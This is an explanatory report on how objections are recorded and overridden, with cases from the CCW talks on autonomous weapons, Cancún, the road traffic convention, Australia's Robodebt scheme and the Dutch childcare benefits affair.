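| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained in 2026. Abstentions don't count towards the majority, so the 5 votes against made up 3 per cent of the 168 that counted. In the CCW, any one of these opponents can block a text if it is a party.

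The committee could only make a request, and its resolution gave the 163 states no way to compel the CCW to act. Three weeks after the vote, the CCW declined to use the word "negotiate". The 163 states may not all have wanted a treaty, since the resolution called for "an instrument", which a government that wants only voluntary guidelines could support. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states pushed for binding rules at the conference, and Løvold had earlier counted 130 that had signalled support for a treaty. Those are still large majorities, but the vote does not prove that 163 states want a ban.

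The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote and open it for signature, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the conference that negotiated the treaty. Supporters then took the same text to the Assembly, where it passed by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three objectors could no longer block the treaty, but they didn't have to join it.

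### Bolivia at Cancún

A chair can sometimes overrule a state without a vote. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia rejected the final package, arguing that the promised cuts in emissions were far too small. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said there was no consensus because his country did not agree. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who was presiding, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one country a veto. She said the record would reflect Bolivia's position and declared the text adopted.

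The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a rule for voting on such decisions, so they work by consensus, which they have not defined. Espinosa could therefore interpret the term, and almost all the parties supported her. A year earlier in Copenhagen, a group of states including Bolivia and Venezuela had objected to a political agreement, and the conference only "took note" of the agreement. A chair can evidently disregard at least one objection safely, but no rule specifies how many.

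Bolivia's objection was recorded and overruled. The reason given was procedural and did not address whether the emission cuts were adequate. Bolivia threatened to take the matter to the International Court of Justice but did not bring a case.

Thöni would probably have found it harder to do the same in Geneva, even if the anonymous diplomat was right and only one delegation was actively opposed there too. The CCW's parties treat consensus as the absence of any formal objection, and Russia matters more to rules on autonomous weapons than Bolivia does to global emissions. A chair risks little by overruling a small state, but overruling a major military power may produce rules that one of the main users of the weapons ignores. Espinosa's method is therefore easiest to use against the least powerful states, which makes it hard to defend as a general principle.

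Overruling an objection can also cause trouble later. At the 2012 climate conference in Doha, the Qatari chair declared a package adopted while Russia was trying to object. The following June, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus held up the agenda of one of the convention's working bodies throughout a two-week session, demanding a discussion of how the parties take decisions.

### Article 34 bis and the driverless car

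The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 bis, an amendment in force since July 2022, treats this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and laws on its operation. The amendment applies only within the country whose rules cover the system, so one country's approval doesn't oblige its neighbours to let driverless cars in.

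States accepted this change mostly by not responding. The UN Secretary-General circulated the proposal in January 2021, and the parties had twelve months to reject it or ask for a conference. Under the convention, an amendment is accepted if fewer than one third of the parties do either. With about 85 parties, 28 or 29 would have had to do so to stop Article 34 bis. Fewer than that objected, and the amendment entered into force six months after the deadline.

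A party that rejects an amendment in time is not bound by it. It is overruled only in the sense that the others can go ahead, which is milder than what happened to Bolivia. A greater risk is that a government accepts a change without considering it, perhaps because nobody in the transport ministry dealt with the letter. Silence also counts as agreement in the CCW, where the chair asks whether anyone objects and brings down the gavel if no one does. The procedures differ mainly in how many states must object to block a decision.

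| Forum | Objections needed to stop a text | Does the text bind an objector if it passes? |
|---|---|---|
| CCW | 1 of 128 parties | An objector can stop it; a protocol binds only states that join it |
| First Committee | Half of the votes for and against | No, it is a recommendation for everyone |
| Climate convention | More than 1 at Cancún, with no fixed number | The Cancún decisions were not a treaty, but the conference acted on them |
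| 1968 Convention on Road Traffic | One third of the parties | No, if it objects within twelve months |

The road traffic procedure could suit some rules on weapons. A protocol might let its parties update technical provisions, such as how to test a system, unless a third of them objected. But the parties would first have to adopt that protocol by consensus. States that refused even to promise negotiations would probably resist a clause that weakened their veto.

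### Whether consensus is worth its price

Supporters of consensus want the states that build and use autonomous weapons to help write the rules. Britain, China and Russia all defended the CCW as the place to write them at the preparatory meeting. The September elements give this position some support, because the United States and Russia accepted a description of the weapons based on capability, and measures for keeping them under control. A majority could have voted for stronger elements, but American and Russian commanders would then have had less reason to follow them.

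Major powers can stay out of a treaty written without them. After talks in the CCW failed, a group of states adopted a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia did not join, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Defenders of the ban can answer that more than a hundred states have given up a weapon that the CCW left unregulated, and that a treaty can put pressure even on states outside it. Still, a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would at first mostly bind states that have few of them.

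The argument's weakness is that keeping powerful states in the negotiations has produced few rules for them to follow. The CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003. In 2006, a proposed protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines failed after five years of work, and Austria could do little more than record its concern, as an official United Nations summary shows. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses some states of using consensus as a weapon against progress. Reaching Critical Will made a similar complaint in its report on the 2023 meeting.

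Consensus also favours states that are satisfied with the existing law, because no new rules apply if talks fail. The other states have to decide whether a weak text is better than none. Meyer, whose government had proposed a binding protocol, told reporters that states could not leave the table "with empty hands", which helps explain why those that wanted new rules conceded so much. But a state with real security concerns may have no other protection against a majority that doesn't own the weapons or face the same enemies.

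The case for a veto is much stronger when a text claims to describe what the law already requires of every state than when the decision is whether to start negotiating a protocol. Such a text should have the agreement of the states it describes, or it will mislead commanders about their obligations. Starting negotiations doesn't oblige anyone to accept the outcome. Russia could have let the talks begin, argued against every article and then declined to join. By blocking the word "negotiate", it limited what 127 other parties could promise one another within the CCW, to avoid rules that could not have bound it without its consent.

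Russia may reply that a protocol would influence customary law and public opinion even if Russia never joined. That is a real interest, and a statement on the record like Türkiye's would protect at least the legal part of it. The parties could therefore keep consensus for the content of an instrument and let a large majority decide whether to begin work on one. They could also require any state that blocks a text to give its reasons in a public session. Both reforms would probably need consensus, but the second is a smaller change, and a chair could begin by inviting the objector to explain.

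If the expert group stalls again, supporters of a treaty can negotiate outside the CCW, as states did over cluster munitions, or go to the General Assembly, as they did over the arms trade. Nakamitsu urged states to start work on the Monday after the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group that wants to move negotiations out of the CCW in 2028 will have a better case if it has presented a complete draft by then that lists the objections to each article and the states that made them.

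## Legal advice set aside in Australia's Robodebt scheme

In November 2014, Australian government lawyers warned that a planned method of calculating benefit debts might conflict with the law. Four months later, cabinet ministers approved the plan based on a paper that didn't mention the warning, whereas a state that objects at a treaty conference can make sure the other delegations hear it. The government used the method until November 2019, and then had to refund or cancel the debts of several hundred thousand people.

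The Department of Human Services designed the scheme that became known as Robodebt, and paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and legislation. Most of the evidence about their dealings comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge.

### How averaging created debts

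Australian law bases these benefits on what the recipient actually earns each fortnight, so that people who earn nothing for a while get help at that time. The tax office, however, knew only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reprints the commission's overview, describes how the scheme bridged the gap:

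1. The system compared the employer's total with the income that the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, Human Services told the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
4. Wherever this averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the system raised a debt.

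Agreeing was risky because someone who saw her correct annual earnings on the screen would naturally confirm them, with no warning that the system would then average them.

An example with invented rules shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. A cook earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and receives the benefit for the other 13. She declares everything correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26.

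| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Cut implied by averaging: (1,000 − 100) × 50% | No benefit to cut | A$450 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

The false debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, three quarters of what she received. Human Services also added a 10 per cent penalty to debts, which would bring the cook's debt to A$6,435.

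By contrast, a waiter would owe A$5,850 if he earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and claimed the benefit for the same 13 fortnights as the cook without declaring his wages. His employer would also report A$26,000, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the annual total. If the cook's employer had given the exact dates of her job, the system would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and found no debt, but employers only had to specify the financial year.

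Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of the debts Human Services calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### The checks that officials removed

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years, but a mismatch used to be only a reason to look further. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 files in which an overpayment seemed most likely. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. They seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular.

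Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work themselves. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to get people to respond online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

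In two pilots in 2015, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond to the department, so averaging was likely to become the usual method instead of a last resort. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a November 2015 email recorded that it would not go to her. By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

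After a press outcry, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, brought back a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This involved a person again but left the averaging rule unchanged. An officer who divides the cook's A$26,000 by 26 also gets a debt of A$5,850, however carefully she does it. To get a different result, she would have needed the time and authority to ask the employer for pay records, as officers had done before.

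### From legal advice to cabinet paper

The idea came from compliance staff at Human Services, who believed that the law already allowed averaging. They had misread a section that permits it only in specific circumstances. In October 2014 they described the plan to Social Services at informal meetings where nobody took minutes.

Social Services then asked its own lawyers, who replied that a debt based on annual averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The department's policy staff agreed and added that the amounts might be wrong. But the royal commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the legal advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. SBS reports that a witness, Mr Brown, told the inquiry the advice was so decisive that it should have ended the proposal immediately.

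Human Services learned the substance of the objection in January 2015, when Social Services commented on a draft brief for ministers. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the plan, sent the comments to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". One of them replied with an answer drafted by another official, Jayson Ryman. Withnell then removed all references to averaging and to the need for legislation from the draft brief. Withnell, Ryman and the colleague who replied all later accepted that the answer contained no sensible response to the legal point.

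Social Services repeated its objection, with some success. The brief that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, received in February warned that the plan would need a change in the law, but didn't make clear that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed the brief on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the plan together with the necessary legislative change.

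By 3 March, eleven days later, officials had drafted a cabinet submission that said the plan needed no legislation. The final version did not mention averaging and promised no change in how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

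Officials had not dropped averaging in those eleven days. The submission still provided for 866,857 reviews, and expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The commission therefore did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed. The file contained a warning and, soon afterwards, a contrary assurance, but no reason for the change.

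### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the scheme, including whether it was lawful. Human Services still had no legal advice of its own on averaging. Its acting secretary asked for advice on 6 January, but the commission found that the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, told staff to stop working on the request because the advice might expose the problem to the Ombudsman.

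Some of the department's lawyers were also uneasy. Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel, told the inquiry he had raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023). Holmes called the departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get".

Social Services already held legal advice from 2014 that it didn't want to disclose, and its officials didn't mention it when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. They then asked one of the lawyers who had written it for a new opinion. She wrote that the government could rely on averaging "as a last resort" if a recipient gave no information, but cited no statute or case to support this.

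On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. The commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, decided to withhold the 2014 advice. Meanwhile Human Services had given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed, which referred to legislation, so the Ombudsman's staff asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions and said that Human Services had adjusted the process after the first one by letting people correct the tax data, although that had always been part of the plan.

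By then the Ombudsman had the original objection, a later opinion that contradicted it, and a weak explanation for the difference. In his April 2017 report, he criticised how the department ran the system but did not question whether averaging was lawful. He gave considerable weight to a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, stating that the system met legal requirements. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

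### Tribunal rulings and questions from staff

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set aside decisions by federal agencies. Several of its members cancelled debts because averaging did not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. A ruling on 8 March 2017, while the Ombudsman was still investigating, reached this conclusion through reasoning that applied to the whole scheme.

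Human Services did not appeal. It followed the ruling in that case, looked for other evidence of the person's income, and kept averaging everyone else's. The law required due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and an agreement between the departments required Human Services to refer significant ones to Social Services. But the tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level, so a second recipient with the same complaint had no way to find out that the first had won.

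The manager of the appeals branch at Human Services sent summaries of the rulings to the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, in April and May 2017. That July the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference, and Musolino emailed a summary of his paper to Campbell the same evening. Neither Musolino nor Campbell then sought outside advice.

Staff who worked on the cases objected as well. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the new process didn't collect the information needed to calculate a debt. She told her supervisor, a help desk and her directors in 2016, and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

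In March 2018 the department's new head, Renée Leon, read about a ruling by a law professor, Terry Carney, and asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that the department had not, because it had acted on the information it had. Leon accepted this, which the commission considered reasonable for someone new to the post. The commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for telling Leon, around the same time, that the department's legal position was strong.

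### The draft of 2018 and the opinion of 2019

At Social Services, Kristin Lumley had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017. An article that Carney published in April 2018 strengthened her doubts, and she asked for permission to consult outside lawyers, but her superiors refused. In July a more senior colleague, Allyson Essex, commissioned the advice. In August the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the government could not determine someone's entitlement by averaging tax data.

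Nobody acted on the draft or asked the firm to finalise it. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that Holmes later found the in-house legal teams of both departments were "compromised".

It took court cases to end the scheme. Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers told Human Services that averaging could not establish a debt in Masterton's case. The department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, but also took steps to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers.

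In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without evidence that the recipient's income had been steady. Social Services' lawyers had raised substantially the same objection almost five years earlier. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying solely on averaging. It then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish the debt.

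### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The A$1.751 billion probably includes the refunds, since the two sums add up to about A$2.5 billion, far more than Jones's total.

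Recipients had also brought a class action. The government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, for A$112 million in compensation. The claimants later reopened the matter, using emails and drafts from the royal commission's evidence to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million, by which time most of them had waited more than five years.

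### Who was responsible

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate, arguing that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose sanctions, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. It later reversed that decision. The commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, so a deputy commissioner led the investigation from April 2025. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) contains the deputy commissioner's findings.

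| Person | Royal commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Acted deliberately to mislead cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the cabinet paper |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
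| Annette Musolino, Human Services | Failed to advise that the legal position was weak | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, Human Services | Knew that the cabinet paper was misleading and stayed silent | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

Campbell told the royal commission that her failure to correct the cabinet paper was an oversight. Someone can fail badly in a job without being corrupt under the anti-corruption law, so the two columns conflict less than they seem to. The commission will not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It concluded that there wasn't enough admissible evidence, since courts can't use the key admissions that witnesses made to it.

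Morrison's case is the most relevant to recorded objections. He signed a brief that said legislation was necessary, then took cabinet a paper that said it wasn't. In 2026 he said that he had relied on departmental advice and that the advice was wrong, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*. Ministers do have to rely on officials for technical points of law, but they don't need legal training to ask which of two conflicting documents is right.

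The investigators heard witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises this decision, which the deputy commissioner had defended partly on the grounds that public hearings could put later prosecutions at risk. The criticism has some merit now that there will be no referral, although she could not have been sure of that in advance. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the government released the sealed chapter in 2026 and that the attorney-general told parliament all the investigations arising from the royal commission were over.

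### What the government has changed

The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, 56 of the royal commission's 57 recommendations. The commission numbered all but the last, which would repeal the exemption that keeps cabinet documents out of freedom of information requests. That exemption matters here because, if outsiders had been able to read the 2015 submission, they might have noticed that it didn't mention averaging.

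According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the royal commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Progress on automated decisions is harder to identify. The royal commission recommended considering a general law that would give people a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed and let independent experts examine the underlying rules. It also suggested a body to audit automated decision systems. The government began consulting on a legal framework in November 2024. A narrower privacy reform is due to require agencies and companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate, starting on 10 December 2026.

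### Where a duty to answer would have mattered

The government's count of reviews shows how much depended on when the scheme stopped.

| Version of the scheme | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Online system, before 2017 | 220,439 | 19% |
| Revised system, from early 2017 | 681,292 | 59% |
| Third version, from October 2018 | 247,459 | 22% |

Four fifths of the reviews took place after the Ombudsman's inquiry had begun, though not every review led to a debt, and some debts were based on better evidence than income averaging.

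A duty to record and answer the objection would most likely have changed the decision in March 2015. If officials had been required to attach the 2014 advice to the cabinet paper and reply to it, they would have had three options. They could have proposed a law that retrospectively changed people's entitlements, which parliament and the public would probably have resisted. They could have abandoned averaging and lost most of the savings. Or they could have argued that the lawyers were wrong, in front of ministers and officials from other departments who had less reason to protect the plan.

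The third option is a real weakness. The advice said only that averaging "may not" comply, and an official determined to proceed could have commissioned a more favourable opinion, as Social Services did two years later. To account for this, the royal commission recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need legislation, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, has reviewed and agreed with it. This works better than a safeguard that depends on a department head objecting, as a British written direction does, because Campbell did not object.

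The Clayton Utz draft of August 2018 gave the government a second, though late, chance to stop the scheme. The royal commission has since recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they won't. Under that rule, Social Services would have had to decide by November 2018 whether to finalise the draft. The only defensible reason not to would have been to get a better opinion, and the Solicitor-General would probably have given the same answer as in September 2019. The government might then have stopped the scheme many months earlier and spared some of the people affected by its third version.

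In November 2014, by contrast, the lawyers had put their objection in writing, and their colleagues agreed with it. The lawyers still needed a way to get it to the department designing the scheme, and then to cabinet.

A duty to answer would not have done much in 2017 either, because Social Services did answer the Ombudsman, and its answer was false. Giving him the original instructions to the lawyers would have helped more, since they showed that the 2014 advice concerned the same plan. The royal commission has proposed a legal duty on officials to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, along with stronger powers to obtain information. Even so, the Ombudsman already had two contradictory opinions in 2017 and did not press the point in his report.

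The tribunal's members also gave reasons, and they could cancel a debt. Human Services could comply with each ruling and keep the scheme because each ruling applied to only one person and the tribunal did not publish it. The royal commission therefore recommended publishing first-level rulings that contain significant conclusions of law. If the tribunal had published its ruling of 8 March 2017, every recipient with an averaged debt could have cited it, and the department would have had to appeal or end the scheme.

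## An internal warning left unanswered in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a legal adviser sent a warning in March 2017 that reached all the responsible managers within a day, whereas the lawyers who doubted Robodebt had to get theirs from one department to another. The Dutch managers discussed the warning and acted on part of it, but nobody replied in writing, and parliament didn't see the document until October 2020. The government resigned over the affair three months later.

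The Dutch state covers part of what parents pay for childcare. Toeslagen, then the tax authority's benefits division, paid in advance and often checked only afterwards, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). A parent who lost her entitlement could therefore have to repay thousands of euros she had already spent.

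### How the model chose claims

From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen used a self-learning risk model to pick new and changed claims for manual review. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior minister responsible, describes the steps:

1. Staff gave the model thousands of past claims that reviewers had found correct or incorrect. The model worked out which features went with mistakes and how much weight each should have.
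2. Every month, before payment, it scored each draft decision from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2.
3. Toeslagen passed the highest-scoring claims to reviewers, as many as they had time for.
4. The reviewers checked each claim against the law and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. Meanwhile Toeslagen held back the new benefit, or the increase the parent had asked for, sometimes for months.

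The features included income, the number of children, the distance to the childcare and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher, while people with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Staff had added the citizenship feature after a gang claimed benefits in the names of people it had briefly brought over from Bulgaria, and because they had seen foreign applicants make more mistakes. Its weight shrank as the model learned from new cases, and Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Non-citizens, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented among the 1,000 highest scores. The ministry attributed this partly to poorer families receiving larger benefits, but did not rule out bias.

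Reviewers didn't know the score or the reason for the selection, so a reviewer who saw one foreign single mother after another couldn't tell whether the model was at fault. Most of Toeslagen's staff held jobs that required only basic vocational training, and the law gave them little discretion. They took part in the process but lacked both the information and the authority that meaningful control requires.

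Toeslagen shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it didn't comply with the GDPR. Managers only approved its data protection impact assessment in March 2021, so while the model was running, there was no approved assessment in which a data protection officer could have recorded an objection.

### How much of the harm came from the model

The model affected which parents came under scrutiny, but the law determined the size of their debts. For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, held that a parent who hadn't paid all of her own share of the childcare costs lost her benefit for the whole year. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000, and the parent pays €900 of the remaining €1,000. She is €100 short and has to repay the full €9,000. She would owe the same amount whether a model, a random check or a tip-off led the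 reviewer to her file.

Many of the best-known victims came under suspicion through investigations of intermediaries, not through the model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find intermediaries, such as childminding agencies, that might be organising fraud. When the team suspected an agency, Toeslagen could treat all the agency's clients as suspects. In a "soft stop" it halted their payments before their deadline for sending evidence had passed. In a "hard stop" it cancelled the benefit retroactively and demanded the money back.

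In the case that staff called Hawaii, the team began with health inspectors' reports about one agency, and in 2014 Toeslagen stopped the benefits of about 300 parents. Specialist staff handled such files by hand, so removing the risk model would not have helped these families. A milder repayment rule would have helped both them and the parents the model selected. The model still caused harm, because it exposed poor and foreign parents to that rule more often than other parents.

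### What Sandra Palmen advised

Sandra Palmen became Toeslagen's first coordinator for legal and technical quality in September 2016. The fullest account of her memorandum is *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), an investigation that the finance ministry commissioned from the accountancy firm PwC.

On 8 March 2017, the Council of State ruled that Toeslagen had stopped a Hawaii parent's benefit carelessly and in breach of the rules on suspending payments. Palmen wrote her memorandum two days later. She still thought the case against the agency was strong, but she concluded that Toeslagen had used the wrong legal ground against the parents, disregarded their legal protection and left their objections unanswered for two years. She had found no sign of working instructions, and she judged that Toeslagen had acted *laakbaar*, or reprehensibly.

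She advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaints and compensate them through a settlement in which they would give up further appeals. She also wanted the managers to rethink how Toeslagen made such decisions.

One manager replied that the impact was alarming and that this would become an exceptionally big issue. The manager also suggested changing a sentence in which Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal to the Council of State, and that she would have advised against it. The suggested wording was that a different choice "could/should" have been made, which left out that Toeslagen had appealed without consulting its own adviser.

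### What the managers did with the advice

The management team briefly discussed the memorandum on 14 March, at an away day with no formal agenda. The minutes record the lost court case but not Palmen's advice. The memorandum had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody sent it to the team's secretary, who would have filed it.

The managers agreed to improve the decision process and to set up a working group on the Hawaii parents. Staff finished new flow charts for the process in June 2018. The working group kept no minutes. It opposed the settlement because parents would lose their right to appeal, and wanted instead to recalculate each parent's benefit from documents. The parents' lawyer wanted a single settlement for all her clients, plus damages. She objected to supplying more documents because Toeslagen had not acted on earlier ones and disputed what counted as proof. Toeslagen replied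 that the law did not allow a group settlement. The talks stalled in June 2017 and failed for good in September.

The managers did respond to the memorandum, and the group had a fair point about appeals. But Palmen could have replied that a settlement need not include a waiver, and a more senior official could have chosen between the two positions. This would have required someone to write down the group's reasons and send them up. Toeslagen's director did not mention the memorandum to the head of the tax authority because he wanted to wait for the findings of the National Ombudsman, who was already investigating. Palmen left in May, partly because she disagreed with where the managers had placed her post in the organisation.

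According to a draft of PwC's report, a colleague wrote in March 2020 that Toeslagen had rejected her proposal to stop the Hawaii case. If he was right, the managers overruled her advice without recording who decided or why.

### Why later searches missed the memorandum

Several people looked for documents about the case over the next three years.

| When | Who was searching | Why the memorandum stayed hidden |
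|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | The tax authority's auditors | They searched the names of files and folders but not their contents |
| June 2019 | Officials preparing a letter to parliament | They dropped the factsheet that mentioned it |
| July to November 2019 | RTL Nieuws, through a freedom of information request | The ministry released a note that listed the draft factsheets, but not the factsheets |
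| March 2020 | The central government's audit service | It learned of the memorandum two days before publication and considered it outside its criteria |
| August 2020 | A parliamentary committee | Palmen supplied it, but an official did not pass it on because it hadn't reached the top of the tax authority |

The June 2019 search came closest to bringing the memorandum to the state secretary, Menno Snel. A new review had found the investigation of the agency itself unsound, and Snel asked whether anyone had raised doubts before. A colleague asked Palmen, who sent her memorandum the same day. The next day an official asked a colleague not to forward it or save it in the ministry's document system. The official told PwC that the request was meant to avoid confusion in reconstructing the memorandum's route.

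A draft factsheet that mentioned the memorandum went to the ministry's top official and the head of the tax authority, but officials replaced it on 7 June. PwC found no clear explanation for the replacement. According to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, no one took minutes of that week's meetings, although lists of action points served as a partial record.

DutchNews.nl's *Senior civil servants did see ‘explosive’ benefit scandal memo* (2021) reports that two news organisations reconstructed the events and concluded that both officials must have known of the warning. PwC found no evidence that they or Snel received the memorandum itself. These findings may both be right, since the officials could have read a factsheet about the memorandum without opening the memorandum. PwC's evidence was also incomplete, because one former manager refused an interview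 and Snel would not let the investigators look at his private phone.

Handing over only the warnings that reached the top excludes those that middle managers kept to themselves, although whether a warning reached the top is a reasonable test of what a minister knew. In October 2020 MPs found the reference to the memorandum in the old draft factsheet and asked for the document by name. The ministry sent parliament a redacted copy on 20 October and the full text on 4 December.

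A later state secretary called Palmen's analysis very apt and regretted that Toeslagen had not followed her advice, according to another set of answers from the Tweede Kamer. But her advice concerned about 300 parents, less than 1 per cent of the victims the state now recognises. Following it would have spared the others only if Toeslagen had then re-examined its other cases.

### Other warnings and the answers to them

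| Warning | Answer |
|---|---|
| In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator | Toeslagen explained it. The deputy ombudsman accepted that its design didn't discriminate but warned that its effects could |
| In 2017 two tip-offs told the data protection authority that Toeslagen recorded dual nationality and might select people by nationality | The tax authority denied both in July 2017, and Toeslagen's director corrected the denial in April 2019 |
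| In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised Toeslagen's treatment of 232 families in the Hawaii case | The state secretary told MPs that since mid-2016 Toeslagen had stopped benefits only after asking for evidence. Talks with the lawyer resumed and failed |

The Ombudsman found that Toeslagen had given too little weight to the parents' position, acted unfairly when it stopped their benefits, and dealt too slowly with their objections. The state secretary's reply covered future claimants but not people who had already lost their money. Later, the Children's Ombudsman, Margrite Kalverboer, wrote to the tax authority that it had neglected the children's interests, NL Times reports. She wanted it to adapt its systems because so many of its decisions were fully automated.

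The 2017 denial resembles the false answer that Australian officials gave their Ombudsman that year. In both cases the regulator asked the right question, but the correct answer emerged more than a year later.

### Fines and inquiries

In July 2020, the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that Toeslagen had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, included citizenship in its risk model and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The last two uses were also discriminatory. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Public bodies pay such fines to the treasury, so the fines have their effect mostly through publicity.

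The parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), it found that the finance ministry had run the benefit as a mass process that seldom considered individual circumstances, and that judges had failed to protect parents. A wider parliamentary inquiry concluded in February 2024 that government, parliament and the courts had all been blind to people and the law, and that such a scandal could happen again.

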